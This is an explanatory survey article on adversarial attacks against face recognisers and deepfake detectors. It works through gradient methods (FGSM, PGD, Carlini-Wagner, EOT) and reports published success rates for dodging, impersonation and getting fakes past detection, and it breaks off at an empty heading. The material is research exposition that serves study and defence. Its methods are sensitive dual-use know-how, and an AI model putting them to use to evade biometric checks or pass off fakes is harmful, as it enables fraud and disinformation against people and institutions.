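# Adversarial image attacks on face recognition systems and deepfake detectors

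## What do these systems compute, and how can an altered image mislead them?

Face recognition systems estimate whose face an image shows. Deepfake detectors estimate whether an image or video of a face is a genuine recording or was made by generative software. *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (Vakhshiteh, Nickabadi and Ramachandra, 2020) describes uses of face recognition that range from photo tagging on social media to automated border control. Deepfake detectors are meant mainly to counter fraud and disinformation. Current systems of both kinds are neural networks, which turn an image into an answer through millions of multiplications and additions. Training on example images sets the coefficients in that arithmetic, which are called the network's parameters.

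In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that small, deliberate changes to an image can make such a network give a wrong answer, even when a person sees no difference. Researchers call an input altered in this way an adversarial example. It can stop a face recogniser from matching a person to their own record, make it match them to somebody else's, or make a deepfake detector label a fake as real. Both kinds of system reduce an image to a score and compare it with a threshold, so an attacker searches for pixel changes that move the score across that threshold.

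### How a face recogniser reaches a match

A face recognition system first locates the face in the picture and marks a few landmarks on it, typically the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. It then rotates, scales and crops the picture so that these points always fall in about the same places. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018), which describes a recogniser that attack papers often target, uses five landmarks and a crop of 112 × 112 pixels. A network converts the crop into an embedding, a list of numbers (512 in ArcFace) that represents the face in every later step.

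Engineers train the network to name the person in each training photo, a task they later discard, and the network learns to produce useful embeddings in the process. One of the ArcFace training sets holds 5.8 million images of about 85,000 people. During training, the network's last layer stores one direction for each person, roughly the centre of the embeddings of that person's photos. The software scales every embedding and every centre to the same length, so that only the angle between them matters. ArcFace adds a fixed penalty of 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees, to the angle between a photo's embedding and the centre for the person it shows. To reach a low training loss, the network must therefore place the embeddings of one person's photos closer together than it would need to just to name the person correctly.

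After training, engineers remove the layer of centres and keep the part that produces embeddings. A deployed recogniser has to handle people who never appeared in its training data, so it has no list of names to choose from. To compare two faces with embeddings a and b, it computes their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖a‖ is the length of a. The result is 1 when the embeddings point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Some recognisers use a distance instead. *An Evaluation of Forensic Facial Recognition* (2023) compares ArcFace with FaceNet, an older system whose embeddings contain 128 numbers. In FaceNet, a small squared distance between embeddings suggests that they belong to the same person. For embeddings of length one, the squared distance equals 2 − 2cos(a, b),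 so either measure leads to the same decisions. When a record holds several photos, Deng and colleagues average the photos' embeddings.

The system reports a match when the similarity exceeds a decision threshold. In verification, or one-to-one matching, it compares an image with one known face, as when a phone checks its owner. In identification, or one-to-many matching, it searches a whole database, called a gallery. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests commercial algorithms on both tasks, and Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018) describes how the programme grew from one to the other.

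A higher threshold produces fewer false matches and more missed ones. In NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), the rate of missed identifications depends on the threshold, the number of people in the gallery and how many candidates an examiner looks through. The report uses a threshold of zero to represent investigations, in which the system returns its best candidates, however weak, and a person inspects them. NIST gives police work after an event as an example, and contrasts it with aircraft boarding and access control, where the software decides alone and false positives must be rare. A person can evade an automated watchlist by pushing the similarity score below the threshold, but evades an investigator's ranked list only if enough other people score higher that the true record drops out of the candidates on view.

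### What a deepfake detector computes

*Am I a Real or Fake Celebrity?* (Tariq, Jeon and Woo, 2021) defines a deepfake broadly as "believable media generated by a deep neural network". Researchers usually sort facial deepfakes by what the software changes. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, 2026) uses DF40, a collection of 40 techniques in four families. Face swapping puts one person's face on another person's body. Reenactment keeps the face but copies the expression, mouth movement or gaze from someone else's performance. Face editing alters attributes such as age or hair, and entire-face synthesis produces a complete face that need not belong to anyone.

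A typical detector is a two-class model that takes an image x and outputs p(x), the estimated probability that the image is fake. If p(x) reaches the decision threshold τ, the detector labels the image fake. The threshold need not be 0.5. Mamede and colleagues chose the threshold for each of their detectors that gave the best balanced accuracy on a validation set held out from training. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on real images and the accuracy on fakes.

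Attack papers mostly work with the logit, which is the number the network computes just before it converts its output into a probability:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

A probability of 0.5 corresponds to a logit of 0, and a probability of 0.95 to a logit of 2.94. Mamede and colleagues subtract the logit of the threshold τ from the logit of the score p(x) to get a margin, m(x) = logit(p(x)) − logit(τ). The detector labels an image fake when the margin is zero or more and real when it is negative.

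The same description fits detectors of AI-generated images in general, including images without faces. *RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacked images from text-to-image models, defines its detectors this way. Evidence from such detectors is therefore relevant to facial deepfakes too, although a face swap leaves different traces than a fully synthetic image does.

Detectors also make many mistakes when they are not under attack. A model trained on a few manipulation techniques may rely on cues peculiar to them, which makes it less accurate on fakes from an unfamiliar generator. Some fakes pass as real without any adversarial alteration, which makes an attack's effect harder to measure.

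### Budgets, goals and access

An adversarial example is an original image x plus a perturbation δ, a list of small changes, one for each colour value of each pixel. Most studies set a perturbation budget, ε, which is the most that any value may change. Colour values usually run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets each red, green or blue value change by at most 8, about 3% of the range. Mamede and colleagues use this budget, and Eddoubi and colleagues use 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255.

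Mathematicians call this limit an L∞ bound. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) compares it with two alternatives. The L0 distance counts how many pixels change, regardless of how much, and the L2 distance is the straight-line distance between two images, which stays small when many pixels change slightly. Carlini and Wagner add that none of these measures matches human perception perfectly. A change of 8/255 may be invisible in hair or foliage but show up as faint noise on smooth skin.

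The attacker's goal depends on the system:

- Dodging makes a face recogniser fail to match a person to their own record.
- Impersonation makes a face recogniser match one person to another person's record.
- Detector evasion makes a deepfake detector label a fake image as real.

Vakhshiteh and colleagues use "evasion" for any attack that alters the input to a finished system, while other face recognition papers use it only for dodging. Dodging is an untargeted attack, because any wrong answer will do. Impersonation is harder because it is targeted. The attacker must make the system return one particular identity, which leaves less freedom in choosing the changes.

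Attacks differ in the attacker's access to the target as well as in their goal. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target's parameters and can calculate how each pixel affects the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the parameters, and either computes the perturbation on a surrogate model and relies on it transferring to the target, or submits images to the target and learns from its outputs. *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, a survey of attacks on computer vision by Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), adds an intermediate grey-box case, in which the attacker might know the target's architecture but not its parameters. White-box results show how fragile a model is in the worst case, but on their own they are weak evidence about a commercial service whose parameters are secret.

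Other attacks on these systems work differently. A morphing attack blends photos of two people into one picture that matches both. A deepfake can also impersonate someone without any adversarial perturbation, because it resembles them. Tariq and colleagues sent ordinary celebrity deepfakes to recognition services from Microsoft, Amazon and Naver, and up to 78.0% matched the intended celebrity and up to 99.9% matched some celebrity. Adversarial examples change only the image, but some attacks tamper with the model. Poisoning corrupts its training data. A backdoor, often the result of poisoning, is a hidden response that a chosen pattern in the input later triggers.

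### The attack as an optimisation problem

For a deepfake detector, the attacker looks for the perturbation that makes the margin as low as possible:

minimise m(x + δ), with every entry of δ between −ε and ε

The altered image must also be valid, with every pixel value between black and full brightness. The attack succeeds once the fake score drops below the threshold, making the margin negative.

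A face recogniser has no "fake" score to push down and, after training, no list of classes either, so the attack works on embeddings. Let f(x) be the embedding of image x, r a reference photo of the same person and v a photo of the person whom the attacker wants to imitate. Under the same limits on δ, the two goals become:

dodging: minimise cos(f(x + δ), f(r))

impersonation: maximise cos(f(x + δ), f(v))

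Dodging succeeds when the similarity score falls below the threshold, and impersonation succeeds when it rises above the threshold. In a one-to-many search, impersonation may also require the target to score higher than everyone else in the gallery. Impersonation is harder partly because it has to bring the embedding close to one specified point, while dodging can move it in many directions away from the reference.

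### One step: the fast gradient sign method

An attacker with white-box access can use gradients to find useful changes to an image far more quickly than by trying random changes and keeping those that help. The gradient of a function lists, for every input value, how fast the output rises when that value rises slightly. Software computes it by backpropagation, which is also used to adjust a network's parameters during training. In an attack, the parameters stay fixed and the image changes.

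Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Let J be the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The method computes the gradient of J with respect to the image, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves each value by the full budget in that direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x))

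When a detector is given a fake image, a higher loss means a lower fake score. For a recogniser, the attacker replaces J with the cosine similarity, adding a minus sign for dodging. The method discards the size of each gradient entry because the budget limits the change to each pixel value separately. If a change in one direction helps, the largest permitted change helps most, at least when the model responds linearly.

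A linear detector, which multiplies each input value by a fixed weight and adds up the results, shows why invisible changes can have a large effect. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 input values. Suppose that the weights have an average absolute size of 0.001, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, and that the detector gives some fake image a probability of 0.95, or a logit of 2.94. The attacker lowers every value that has a positive weight and raises every value that has a negative one. Each change is tiny, but all of them push the logit down, and the total drop is

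ε × 0.001 × 150,528

With a budget of 2/255 the logit falls by about 1.18, to 1.76. The fake probability is then about 0.85, and a detector with a threshold of 0.5 still catches the image. With a budget of 8/255 the logit falls by about 4.72, to −1.78, and the probability drops to about 0.14. The crossing point lies at almost exactly 5/255. (The calculation ignores pixels that are already fully black or fully bright, which can move in only one direction.)

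Random noise of the same strength barely changes the logit. If each value independently moves up or down by 8/255 with equal probability, the contributions largely cancel. With weights of equal size, the typical shift is about 0.012, nearly 400 times smaller than the shift from the coordinated changes. A detector can therefore handle camera noise well and still fail against a perturbation that is no more visible than that noise.

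Goodfellow and colleagues derive the general rule that with n inputs and an average absolute weight of w, the output shifts by ε × w × n. For a fixed budget per pixel, the effect therefore grows with the number of pixels. A 112 × 112 face crop has a quarter as many inputs as the image in the example, so with the same average weight, a budget of 8/255 would shift the output by 1.18 instead of 4.72. For linear models such as logistic regression, no perturbation within the budget does more damage than the one FGSM produces. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They used a budget of a quarter of the full scale, which would be far too large to go unnoticed on a photograph of a face.

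### How real networks differ from the linear case

In the linear detector the gradient is the same everywhere, so one pattern of changes works for every image, and doubling the budget doubles the effect. A deep network's gradient depends on the image, so the attacker normally computes a new perturbation for each one. The gradient also shifts as the image is altered, so the best direction at the starting point may be a poor one a few steps away. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, cites an experiment on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, in which the error rate under FGSM stayed between about 63% and 69% as the budget rose sixteenfold, from 2 to 32 on the 0 to 255 scale. In a linear model the error rate would have climbed towards 100%.

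The linear picture still describes part of what happens well. Carlini and Wagner took successful adversarial examples for two datasets of small images and measured the target's logit along the straight line from the original image to the altered one. The logit changed almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. Real networks evidently have directions along which small changes add up much as in the worked example, but a single gradient at the original image does not reliably identify them.

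Researchers disagree about why networks have such directions. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) reviews the main proposals. The earliest is that adversarial examples lie in rare pockets of the space of images, where ordinary data almost never fall. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute them to linearity in high dimensions. A later account is that networks learn features that predict the right answer on normal data but can be reversed by tiny changes. This last idea seems plausible for deepfake detectors, because the traces they look for are often faint. None of the attacks below depends on which explanation is right.

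### Many steps: projected gradient descent

The obvious remedy for a bending function is to take small steps and recompute the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this method, projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard test of robustness. It proceeds as follows:

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget around it.
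2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every value by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Project the result back into the permitted range: any value that has strayed more than ε from the original returns to the limit.
5. Repeat from the second step until the loss stops rising.

In symbols, with Π for the projection, each round computes

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇J(xₜ)))

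A random start matters in one case specific to face recognition, when an attacker tries to dodge a match by altering the same photo that serves as the reference. The similarity then starts at exactly 1, its maximum, where the gradient is zero. The method cannot make progress until a small change, such as a random start, moves the image off that point.

Gradient methods can get stuck on a local peak, where every small step lowers the loss although a higher peak exists elsewhere. Mądry and colleagues tested how serious this is by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around single images of handwritten digits and small objects. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but their final losses were nearly the same, and the loss levelled off after a few steps. They conjecture that an attack that uses only gradients will rarely do much better than PGD. Their experiments on particular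 networks do not prove this or rule out isolated perturbations that are far more damaging, but they explain why defenders treat resistance to PGD as a minimum.

Later work has refined the steps. Guo and colleagues describe variants that carry over momentum from earlier gradients. They also report criticism that the sign function discards information about which pixels matter most. Mamede and colleagues run AutoAttack against deepfake detectors. This package combines several attacks, including a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

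### A better target: the Carlini-Wagner margin loss

PGD is a procedure for increasing a loss, but it doesn't specify which loss to use. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the loss used to train most classifiers. Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates and found that cross-entropy did worst, in some settings requiring about three times as much distortion as the best alternative. The cause is the conversion of logits into probabilities. When a network is very confident, small changes to the image hardly affect its output probability, so the gradient is almost zero near the original image and becomes large only close to the decision boundary. In one of their measurements, the average gradient was about a millionth at the original image and about one half at the nearest adversarial example, so no single weighting of the loss against the size of the perturbation works well at both points.

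Their preferred loss works directly on the logits. Write Z_t for the logit of the class that the attacker wants and Z_other for the highest logit among all other classes. The loss is

max(Z_other − Z_t, −κ)

The loss is positive while another class scores higher than the desired one. Once the desired class leads by κ, the loss stops falling, and the optimiser only shrinks the perturbation. κ therefore sets how confident the model should be in the wrong answer. When κ is zero, the attack stops just past the decision boundary. A larger κ requires more distortion but leaves a margin in case the image is later changed or given to a different model.

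In its original form, the attack sets no fixed limit on the size of the perturbation. It minimises that size plus a constant c times the loss, and searches for the smallest c for which the attack succeeds. The resulting perturbations can be so small that rounding to whole pixel values makes some attacks fail, so Carlini and Wagner round their images before checking for success.

The formula is simpler for a deepfake detector because it has only two classes. Mamede and colleagues use max(m(x + δ) + κ, 0), where m is the margin over the detector's threshold, and keep the perturbation δ within a fixed limit. The same formula applies to a dodging attack on a face recogniser, with m replaced by the similarity minus the threshold.

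### Surviving distortion: expectation over transformation

An adversarial image rarely reaches the network unchanged. The recognition pipeline crops, rotates and resizes the face, websites compress uploads, and a camera adds noise and changes the viewing angle. A perturbation that depends on exact pixel values can fail after any of these changes.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced expectation over transformation (EOT) as an answer. The attacker chooses a set of likely distortions T and optimises the average result over all of them instead of the result for one fixed image. For a detector, the objective becomes

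minimise the average of m(t(x + δ)) over random distortions t from T

This average cannot be computed exactly, so the software estimates it. At each step it draws a few random distortions, applies them to the current image, computes the gradient through each distorted copy and moves along the mean gradient. EOT is used together with the other methods. It supplies the objective, which PGD or a similar optimiser then maximises. Mamede and colleagues combine EOT with the Carlini-Wagner loss, using small random rotations, shifts, changes of scale and noise.

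Athalye and colleagues tested the idea on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each with a randomly chosen wrong label as its target. They applied 1,000 new random distortions to every attacked image. On average, 96.4% of the distorted copies received the target label, and only 0.9% received the correct one. They also printed a plastic turtle with an optimised surface pattern, and a classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs taken from various angles. A perturbation has to be larger to survive a wider range of distortions, such as rotation, shifting and rescaling together rather than rotation alone. For the same reason, perturbations that people wear or project onto their faces are usually easy to see.

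### How studies measure success

Researchers measure an attack by how visible it is and how much damage it does. The limit on how much an attack may change an image is only a crude guide to visibility, and many papers add a similarity score. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images and equals 1 when they are identical. Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) compares them through the internal features of a neural network, and lower values mean the images are more alike. Guo and colleagues judge that LPIPS matches human vision more closely than older formulas do, but note that no computed score always agrees with people, which is why some studies ask volunteers to tell the altered image from the original.

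Many papers report damage to a detector as a drop in AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen fake above a randomly chosen real image. An AUROC of 1 means a perfect ranking, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means every fake scores below every real image. The equal error rate, common in biometrics, is the error rate at the threshold where the false acceptance and false rejection rates are equal. A lower value means a more accurate system.

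AUROC is calculated without choosing a threshold, so it can stay high even when the detector in use fails. If an attack pushes every fake below the detector's threshold but leaves all of them scoring above the real images, the AUROC is still 1, although the detector would miss every fake. The AUROC before the attack matters too. Eddoubi and colleagues found that the published versions of two detectors scored only 0.46 and 0.45 on the study's unaltered images, no better than chance, and that retraining raised these scores to 0.99 and 0.84. They also perturbed both real and fake images, each towards the wrong label, which lowers the AUROC more than attacking only the fakes would.

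Papers define the attack success rate (ASR) in different ways. Guo and colleagues divide the number of successful adversarial examples by the number of all adversarial examples. Mamede and colleagues count only fakes that the target detector had labelled correctly before the attack. Suppose that a detector catches 800 of 1,000 fakes, and that after an attack it misses 560 of those 800 as well as the 200 it had already missed. The ASR is 76% by the broader definition and 70% by the narrower one. The gap is wider with a weak detector. If it had caught only 300 fakes and the attack had changed the label of 30 of them, the figures would be 73% and 10%.

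Other choices can change the success rate just as much. Some papers count an image as a success if any of several attempts works, while others report the average across attempts. In targeted attacks, the rate depends on whether researchers choose a random target, the easiest or the hardest, and Carlini and Wagner report all three. For face recognisers, it also depends on the match threshold, since a stricter threshold makes dodging easier and impersonation harder. Two success rates are comparable only if the budget, the threshold and the images in the denominator are the same.

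## How can a fake image or video be made to pass as real?

Three groups of researchers attacked deepfake detectors in early 2020. The detectors were often more than 95% accurate on ordinary test images, but the gradient methods described above got most fakes past them. Later attacks differ mainly in what they change. Some still add noise, while others adjust brightness and blur, filter the image, rebuild it or make the generator produce a slightly different face. Ordinary beauty retouching can have a similar effect.

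### The first attacks

In *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, Carlini and Farid (2020) attacked a strong detector. Sheng-Yu Wang and colleagues had trained it on images from a single generator, ProGAN, yet it also recognised images from ten others, and blurring or JPEG compression barely affected it. ProGAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator trained against a second network that tries to tell its output from real images. Later papers call the detector CNNSpot, and several of them attack it too.

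Carlini and Farid had full access to the detector and changed each colour value by at most 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can store. This cut the AUROC from about 0.95 to 0.0005, so a random fake outscored a random real image about once in 2,000 comparisons. Changing just 1% of the pixels got half of the fakes past the detector, and changing 4% got 89.7% past it. A visible square of noise, 24 pixels wide, worked on any fake without further computation and cut the AUROC to 0.085.

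One version of the attack minimised the L2 distance. A distance of only 0.02, or about a hundredth of one brightness level per colour value, reduced the detection rate to 50%. However, rounding to whole pixel values defeated this version, as it had some of Carlini and Wagner's attacks.

For a black-box attack, Carlini and Farid trained a smaller detector and used it to compute the perturbations. It was much less accurate than CNNSpot, with an AUROC of 0.85, but the altered images still cut CNNSpot's AUROC from 0.96 to 0.22. Both detectors were trained on ProGAN images, which probably helped the attack transfer.

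Gandhi and Jain (2020), in *Adversarial Perturbations Fool Deepfake Detectors*, tested face swaps instead of wholly synthetic images. They made 5,000 celebrity fakes and trained two standard networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, to distinguish them from 5,000 real photos. VGG detected 99.7% of the unaltered fakes and ResNet about 95%. A white-box FGSM attack that changed each pixel value by at most about 5/255 of its range reduced these rates to 0% and 7.5%, and the slower Carlini-Wagner attack reduced both to 0%. When they computed the perturbations on one network and tested them on the other, the detection rates were between 4.6% and 26.6%. Both networks were trained on the same photos, so an attacker without that training data would probably do worse.

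Gandhi and Jain also tried two defences. Lipschitz regularisation adds a training penalty that keeps the detector's gradients small, so that a slight change to the image shifts the logits less. It helped little. Against the white-box Carlini-Wagner attack, the best regularised detector caught 2.2% of the fakes. The other defence, Deep Image Prior, trains a new network to reconstruct the suspect image. The network reproduces natural structure before fine noise, so stopping it early leaves out much of the perturbation. The detector then classifies the reconstructed image.

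On a sample of 100 images, Deep Image Prior caught 95% of the altered fakes that had fooled the detector. But it took nearly half an hour per image, and it wrongly flagged one of the ten real photos in the sample, too few to give a reliable error rate. The perturbations were designed to fool only the detector, so the result is little evidence of how the defence would perform against an attacker who plans for the redrawing step.

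### Attacking every frame of a video

Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Deepfakes*, extended the attack to video. Most video detectors of the time found the face in each frame, cropped it and classified the crop. The researchers altered each crop in small gradient steps, using a loss based on the Carlini-Wagner margin, and put the face back into its frame. They limited the change to 16/255. They tested the attack on two frame-by-frame detectors, XceptionNet and MesoNet, using 70 fake videos from each of four manipulation methods, and on a detector that classifies seven frames at a time, using 200 other fakes.

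On uncompressed video, the white-box attack made XceptionNet label 99.9% of the frames real and MesoNet 98.2%. For XceptionNet, the rate fell to 58.5% when each frame was JPEG-compressed. Hussain and colleagues therefore added expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages over random blurring, noise, shifts and resizing. They also ran black-box attacks that used only the detector's output probabilities. These attacks added random noise to a frame many times and estimated the gradient from how the probability changed.

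Share of frames labelled real after JPEG compression (for the sequence detector, the share of seven-frame sequences):

| Detector | White-box | White-box with EOT | Black-box | Black-box with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XceptionNet | 58.5% | 98.2% | 63.7% | 83.9% |
| MesoNet | 92.7% | 99.5% | 78.2% | 78.3% |
| Sequence detector | 77.7% | 100% | 24.4% | 51.0% |

With EOT, the lowest black-box success rate against a frame-by-frame detector was about 78%, on MesoNet. The sequence detector was more resistant, but the white-box attack with EOT always fooled it. That attack also still worked on the frame-by-frame detectors under stronger compression. In the common H.264 video format, at the setting researchers use for low-quality video, it succeeded on 80.4% of frames against XceptionNet and 90.5% against MesoNet.

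The black-box attack on XceptionNet survived compression better than the plain white-box attack because it made larger changes to the frames, averaging more than 11/255. The plain white-box attack stopped as soon as the detector labelled a frame real, after an average change of about 1/255, so compression easily made the detector label the frame fake again. EOT also used larger changes, which accounts for part of its advantage. When Hussain and colleagues compared the two white-box versions on XceptionNet at the same distortion, about 2/255, EOT raised the success rate on compressed video from 74.7% to 85.0%.

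These rates count every frame that the detector labelled real, including any that it would have mislabelled without the attack. MesoNet's accuracy on unaltered videos ranged from 77% to 90% across the four manipulation methods, so ordinary error probably contributes to its 78% rate. The black-box attack needed 985 queries per frame, or nearly 300,000 for a ten-second clip at 30 frames a second, and EOT more than doubled that number.

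### Noise aimed at frequencies

An image can be written as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse ones that carry the overall shading to fine ones that carry sharp detail. Real and generated images tend to differ in the strength of these patterns, and many detectors use the difference. Diao, Zhai and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerabilities in AI-generated Image Detection*, built an attack on this, the frequency-based post-train Bayesian attack (FPBA). At each step, the software converts the image into its frequencies, multiplies each by a random factor, converts the result back and computes the gradient. If Γ stands for this random change, the objective is to

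minimise the average of log p(Γ(x + δ)) over random Γ, with every entry of δ between −ε and ε

where p is the detector's fake probability. The idea is close to EOT, but the randomness here imitates the variety among detectors, which respond to different frequencies. FPBA adds the ordinary pixel gradient and attaches several small networks to the surrogate, so that one surrogate behaves like a group of slightly different ones.

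Diao and colleagues tested 17 detectors with a budget of 8/255. In their main comparison, FPBA succeeded on 99.6% of images in white-box attacks and 50.5% in transfer attacks, compared with 93.1% and 42.1% for PGD. These figures cover both real images altered to be classified as fake and fakes altered to be classified as real. On fakes alone, the average success rate over six detectors was 89.4%, and the attack failed in most cases only against the vision transformer, a network that compares patches of an image with one another. On a dataset of faces, FPBA had almost no advantage over PGD. With CNNSpot as the surrogate, the transfer rates were 68.5% for FPBA and 68.4% for PGD.

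The same experiments show that a weak attack can make a detector look robust. With full access to CNNSpot, a basic iterative version of FGSM succeeded on just 52.1% of images. PGD, which differed only in starting from a random point, succeeded on 78.3%. Diao and colleagues found that most of the gradient was close to zero on the images from the weaker attack, so that attack had little information about how to change them.

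### Closing the statistical gap

Noise attacks alter one image at a time to get it past one detector's threshold. In *Evading DeepFake Detectors via Adversarial Statistical Consistency*, Hou, Guo and colleagues (2023) instead tried to make a set of fakes resemble a set of real photos, on the theory that different detectors rely on similar features of real photos. Their method, StatAttack, varies the exposure smoothly across the picture, blurs some areas more than others and adds a little noise, all of which also occur in ordinary photography.

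The software tunes all three to reduce the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how far apart two sets of data are. Let h(x) be the features that a surrogate detector computes from image x, and φ a fixed function that expands those features so that averages capture more than their centre. Then

MMD = ‖average of φ(h(x)) over the altered fakes − average of φ(h(y)) over the real photos‖

An MMD near zero means that the surrogate's features no longer separate real images from fakes. On face swaps altered with a ResNet surrogate, StatAttack transferred to three other networks with success rates of 65.9%, 81.3% and 71.2%, compared with 53% to 60% for PGD. Against two detectors that examine frequencies instead of pixels, StatAttack's success rates were only 18.5% and 23.7%, although PGD almost never worked. Detectors evidently do not all measure the same statistics, even though real photos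 may have some in common.

Galdi, Panariello and colleagues (2024), in *2D-Malafide*, replaced the perturbation with a filter. A filter recomputes every pixel as a weighted sum of the pixels around it, as blurring and sharpening do. Galdi and colleagues learned one set of weights m for each deepfake method by solving

maximise the sum of s(xᵢ ∗ m) over many fakes xᵢ

where ∗ applies the filter and s is the detector's score for "real". A filter of 27 × 27 weights has only 729 numbers to learn, and afterwards it works on new fakes from the same method without further optimisation.

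When the attacker had full access to a detector called CADDM, filters of that size raised its equal error rate from at most 2.5% to between 46% and 52%, about as bad as guessing. The filters worked less well on the other detector, where no error rate exceeded 10.3% and some filters made the fakes easier to catch, although Galdi and colleagues describe this black-box damage as substantial too. The larger filters also distorted the face heavily, sometimes beyond recognition. That might not matter if only an automated system checks the fake, but it defeats the purpose of a deepfake meant to persuade people.

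### Rebuilding the image or changing the generator

A generator usually enlarges a small internal image in stages, and this upsampling leaves regular traces. Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues tried to remove them in *FakePolisher* (2020), without using a detector or knowing which generator had made the image. Their software learns a dictionary of patterns from real images, then redraws the fake as closely as possible by combining only those patterns. This removes traces that the patterns cannot reproduce.

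Diao and colleagues tested FakePolisher against six detectors. On average, 77.9% of ProGAN images and 70.9% of Stable Diffusion images got past them. The vision transformer was again the exception on ProGAN images, missing 15.1% of them. The method also visibly blurred fine detail.

An attacker who controls the generator can avoid altering the finished image at all. A generator G turns a list of numbers z, a point in its latent space, into a picture, so the attacker can look for a nearby point whose picture scores as real:

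minimise m(G(z + δ))

Here m is still the detector's margin, but δ now changes the content of the face instead of its pixels. Carlini and Farid tried this with StyleGAN, a face generator with separate inputs for broad features such as pose and fine ones such as freckles. They found that a single setting of the fine input, used across faces, cut CNNSpot's AUROC from 0.99 to 0.17.

*AVA* (2023) describes a latent-space attack that changes recognisable attributes, such as whether the mouth is open. The attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against two commercial detectors. A pixel budget is not a meaningful limit on such attacks, because every pixel can change and the result can still look like an unedited photo. Defences that withstand or remove small perturbations therefore do not obviously apply. The attacker has to accept a somewhat different picture, which matters little for a fake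 profile photo but more for a fake of a specific scene.

In 2024, Abdullah and colleagues adjusted a generator's parameters until surrogate detectors accepted its pictures as real, while keeping each picture true to a text prompt, as Shahjahan, Ben Hamza and colleagues (2026) explain in *On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors*. The share of fakes caught fell by as much as 88 percentage points among the eight detectors they tested.

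### Ordinary face enhancement

Many people smooth their skin or sharpen their features before posting a photo. In *Realism to Deception*, Saeed, Ul Haq and Malik (2025) applied six such methods to deepfake videos and ran six detectors on the results. The methods included simple blurring, a skin-smoothing program called FabSoften and GFPGAN, a neural network that restores damaged portraits. All six are meant to make a face look better, and none is designed to fool a detector or uses information about one.

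After processing with both FabSoften and GFPGAN, 71% to 87% of fakes were labeled real, depending on the detector and the dataset. With Gaussian blur, 36% to 53% were. The strongest combination noticeably changed skin texture and apparent age, and its output had a structural similarity to the original fake of about 0.87, compared with 0.98 for the blur.

These numbers overstate the effect of the retouching, because Saeed and colleagues count every fake labelled real, including those that a detector missed beforehand. Xception labelled 36% of fakes real after the gentlest blur and 35% after the gentlest frequency smoothing. Both left the images almost unchanged, so Xception may well have missed many of these fakes without any retouching. But it missed 76% after the strongest enhancement, and the fakes it would have missed anyway can't explain such a large difference.

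### Why detectors are so easy to mislead

Many of the differences between real and fake photos are invisible. *Media Forensics and DeepFakes* (Verdoliva, 2020) describes the traces that forensic tools have long relied on. Each point on a camera's sensor usually records only one colour, and software fills in the others from neighbouring points, which leaves a faint repeating pattern across the photo. Lenses and sensors add distortions and noise, and JPEG compression leaves a grid because it works block by block. Editing disturbs these patterns. Image generators also leave traces. Hou and colleagues note that some GANs rarely produce fully dark or fully bright areas and that many make fine detail too strong.

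An attacker can exploit a detector's reliance on small traces in two ways. Blurring and rebuilding an image erase the marks of a generator, while adversarial noise and adjusted exposure can imitate the statistics of a camera. Either way, the required change is about as small as the trace, so people see little or nothing. An object classifier is harder to mislead because it can use large, visible shapes. Carlini and Farid found that the perturbation required to reduce an ImageNet classifier to chance performance was more than 16 times larger than for CNNSpot, which has the same architecture.

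They also averaged the perturbations for 2,000 fakes and saw a regular pattern aligned with JPEG's 8 × 8 pixel blocks. They suspect, but have not confirmed, that JPEG artefacts in the training data shaped what CNNSpot learned, which would mean the detector had partly learned to recognise how files were saved.

There is some evidence that attacks work by removing the signs a detector uses to identify fakes. Galdi and colleagues mapped the regions that contributed most to CADDM's decisions. For one type of face swap, these were around the eyes and eyebrows, where the fakes often had visible flaws such as double eyebrows. After filtering, that area no longer stood out. These heat maps are only a rough guide to what a network computes, but Carlini and Farid's results also fit this explanation, since it may be easier to hide the signs of a fake than to forge them. Half of the fakes passed as real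 after a change to 1% of their pixels, while making half of the real images pass as fake required changing nearly 7%.

Diao and colleagues offer another explanation, based on how detectors are trained. A detector that sees fakes from only one or two generators can reach high accuracy by learning a few monotonous patterns, and its training gives it no incentive to learn more. An attacker can then fool it by disturbing only those patterns. This explains why much smaller changes fool detectors than object classifiers, though not why adversarial examples exist at all, since object classifiers have them too.

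### Do broader features help?

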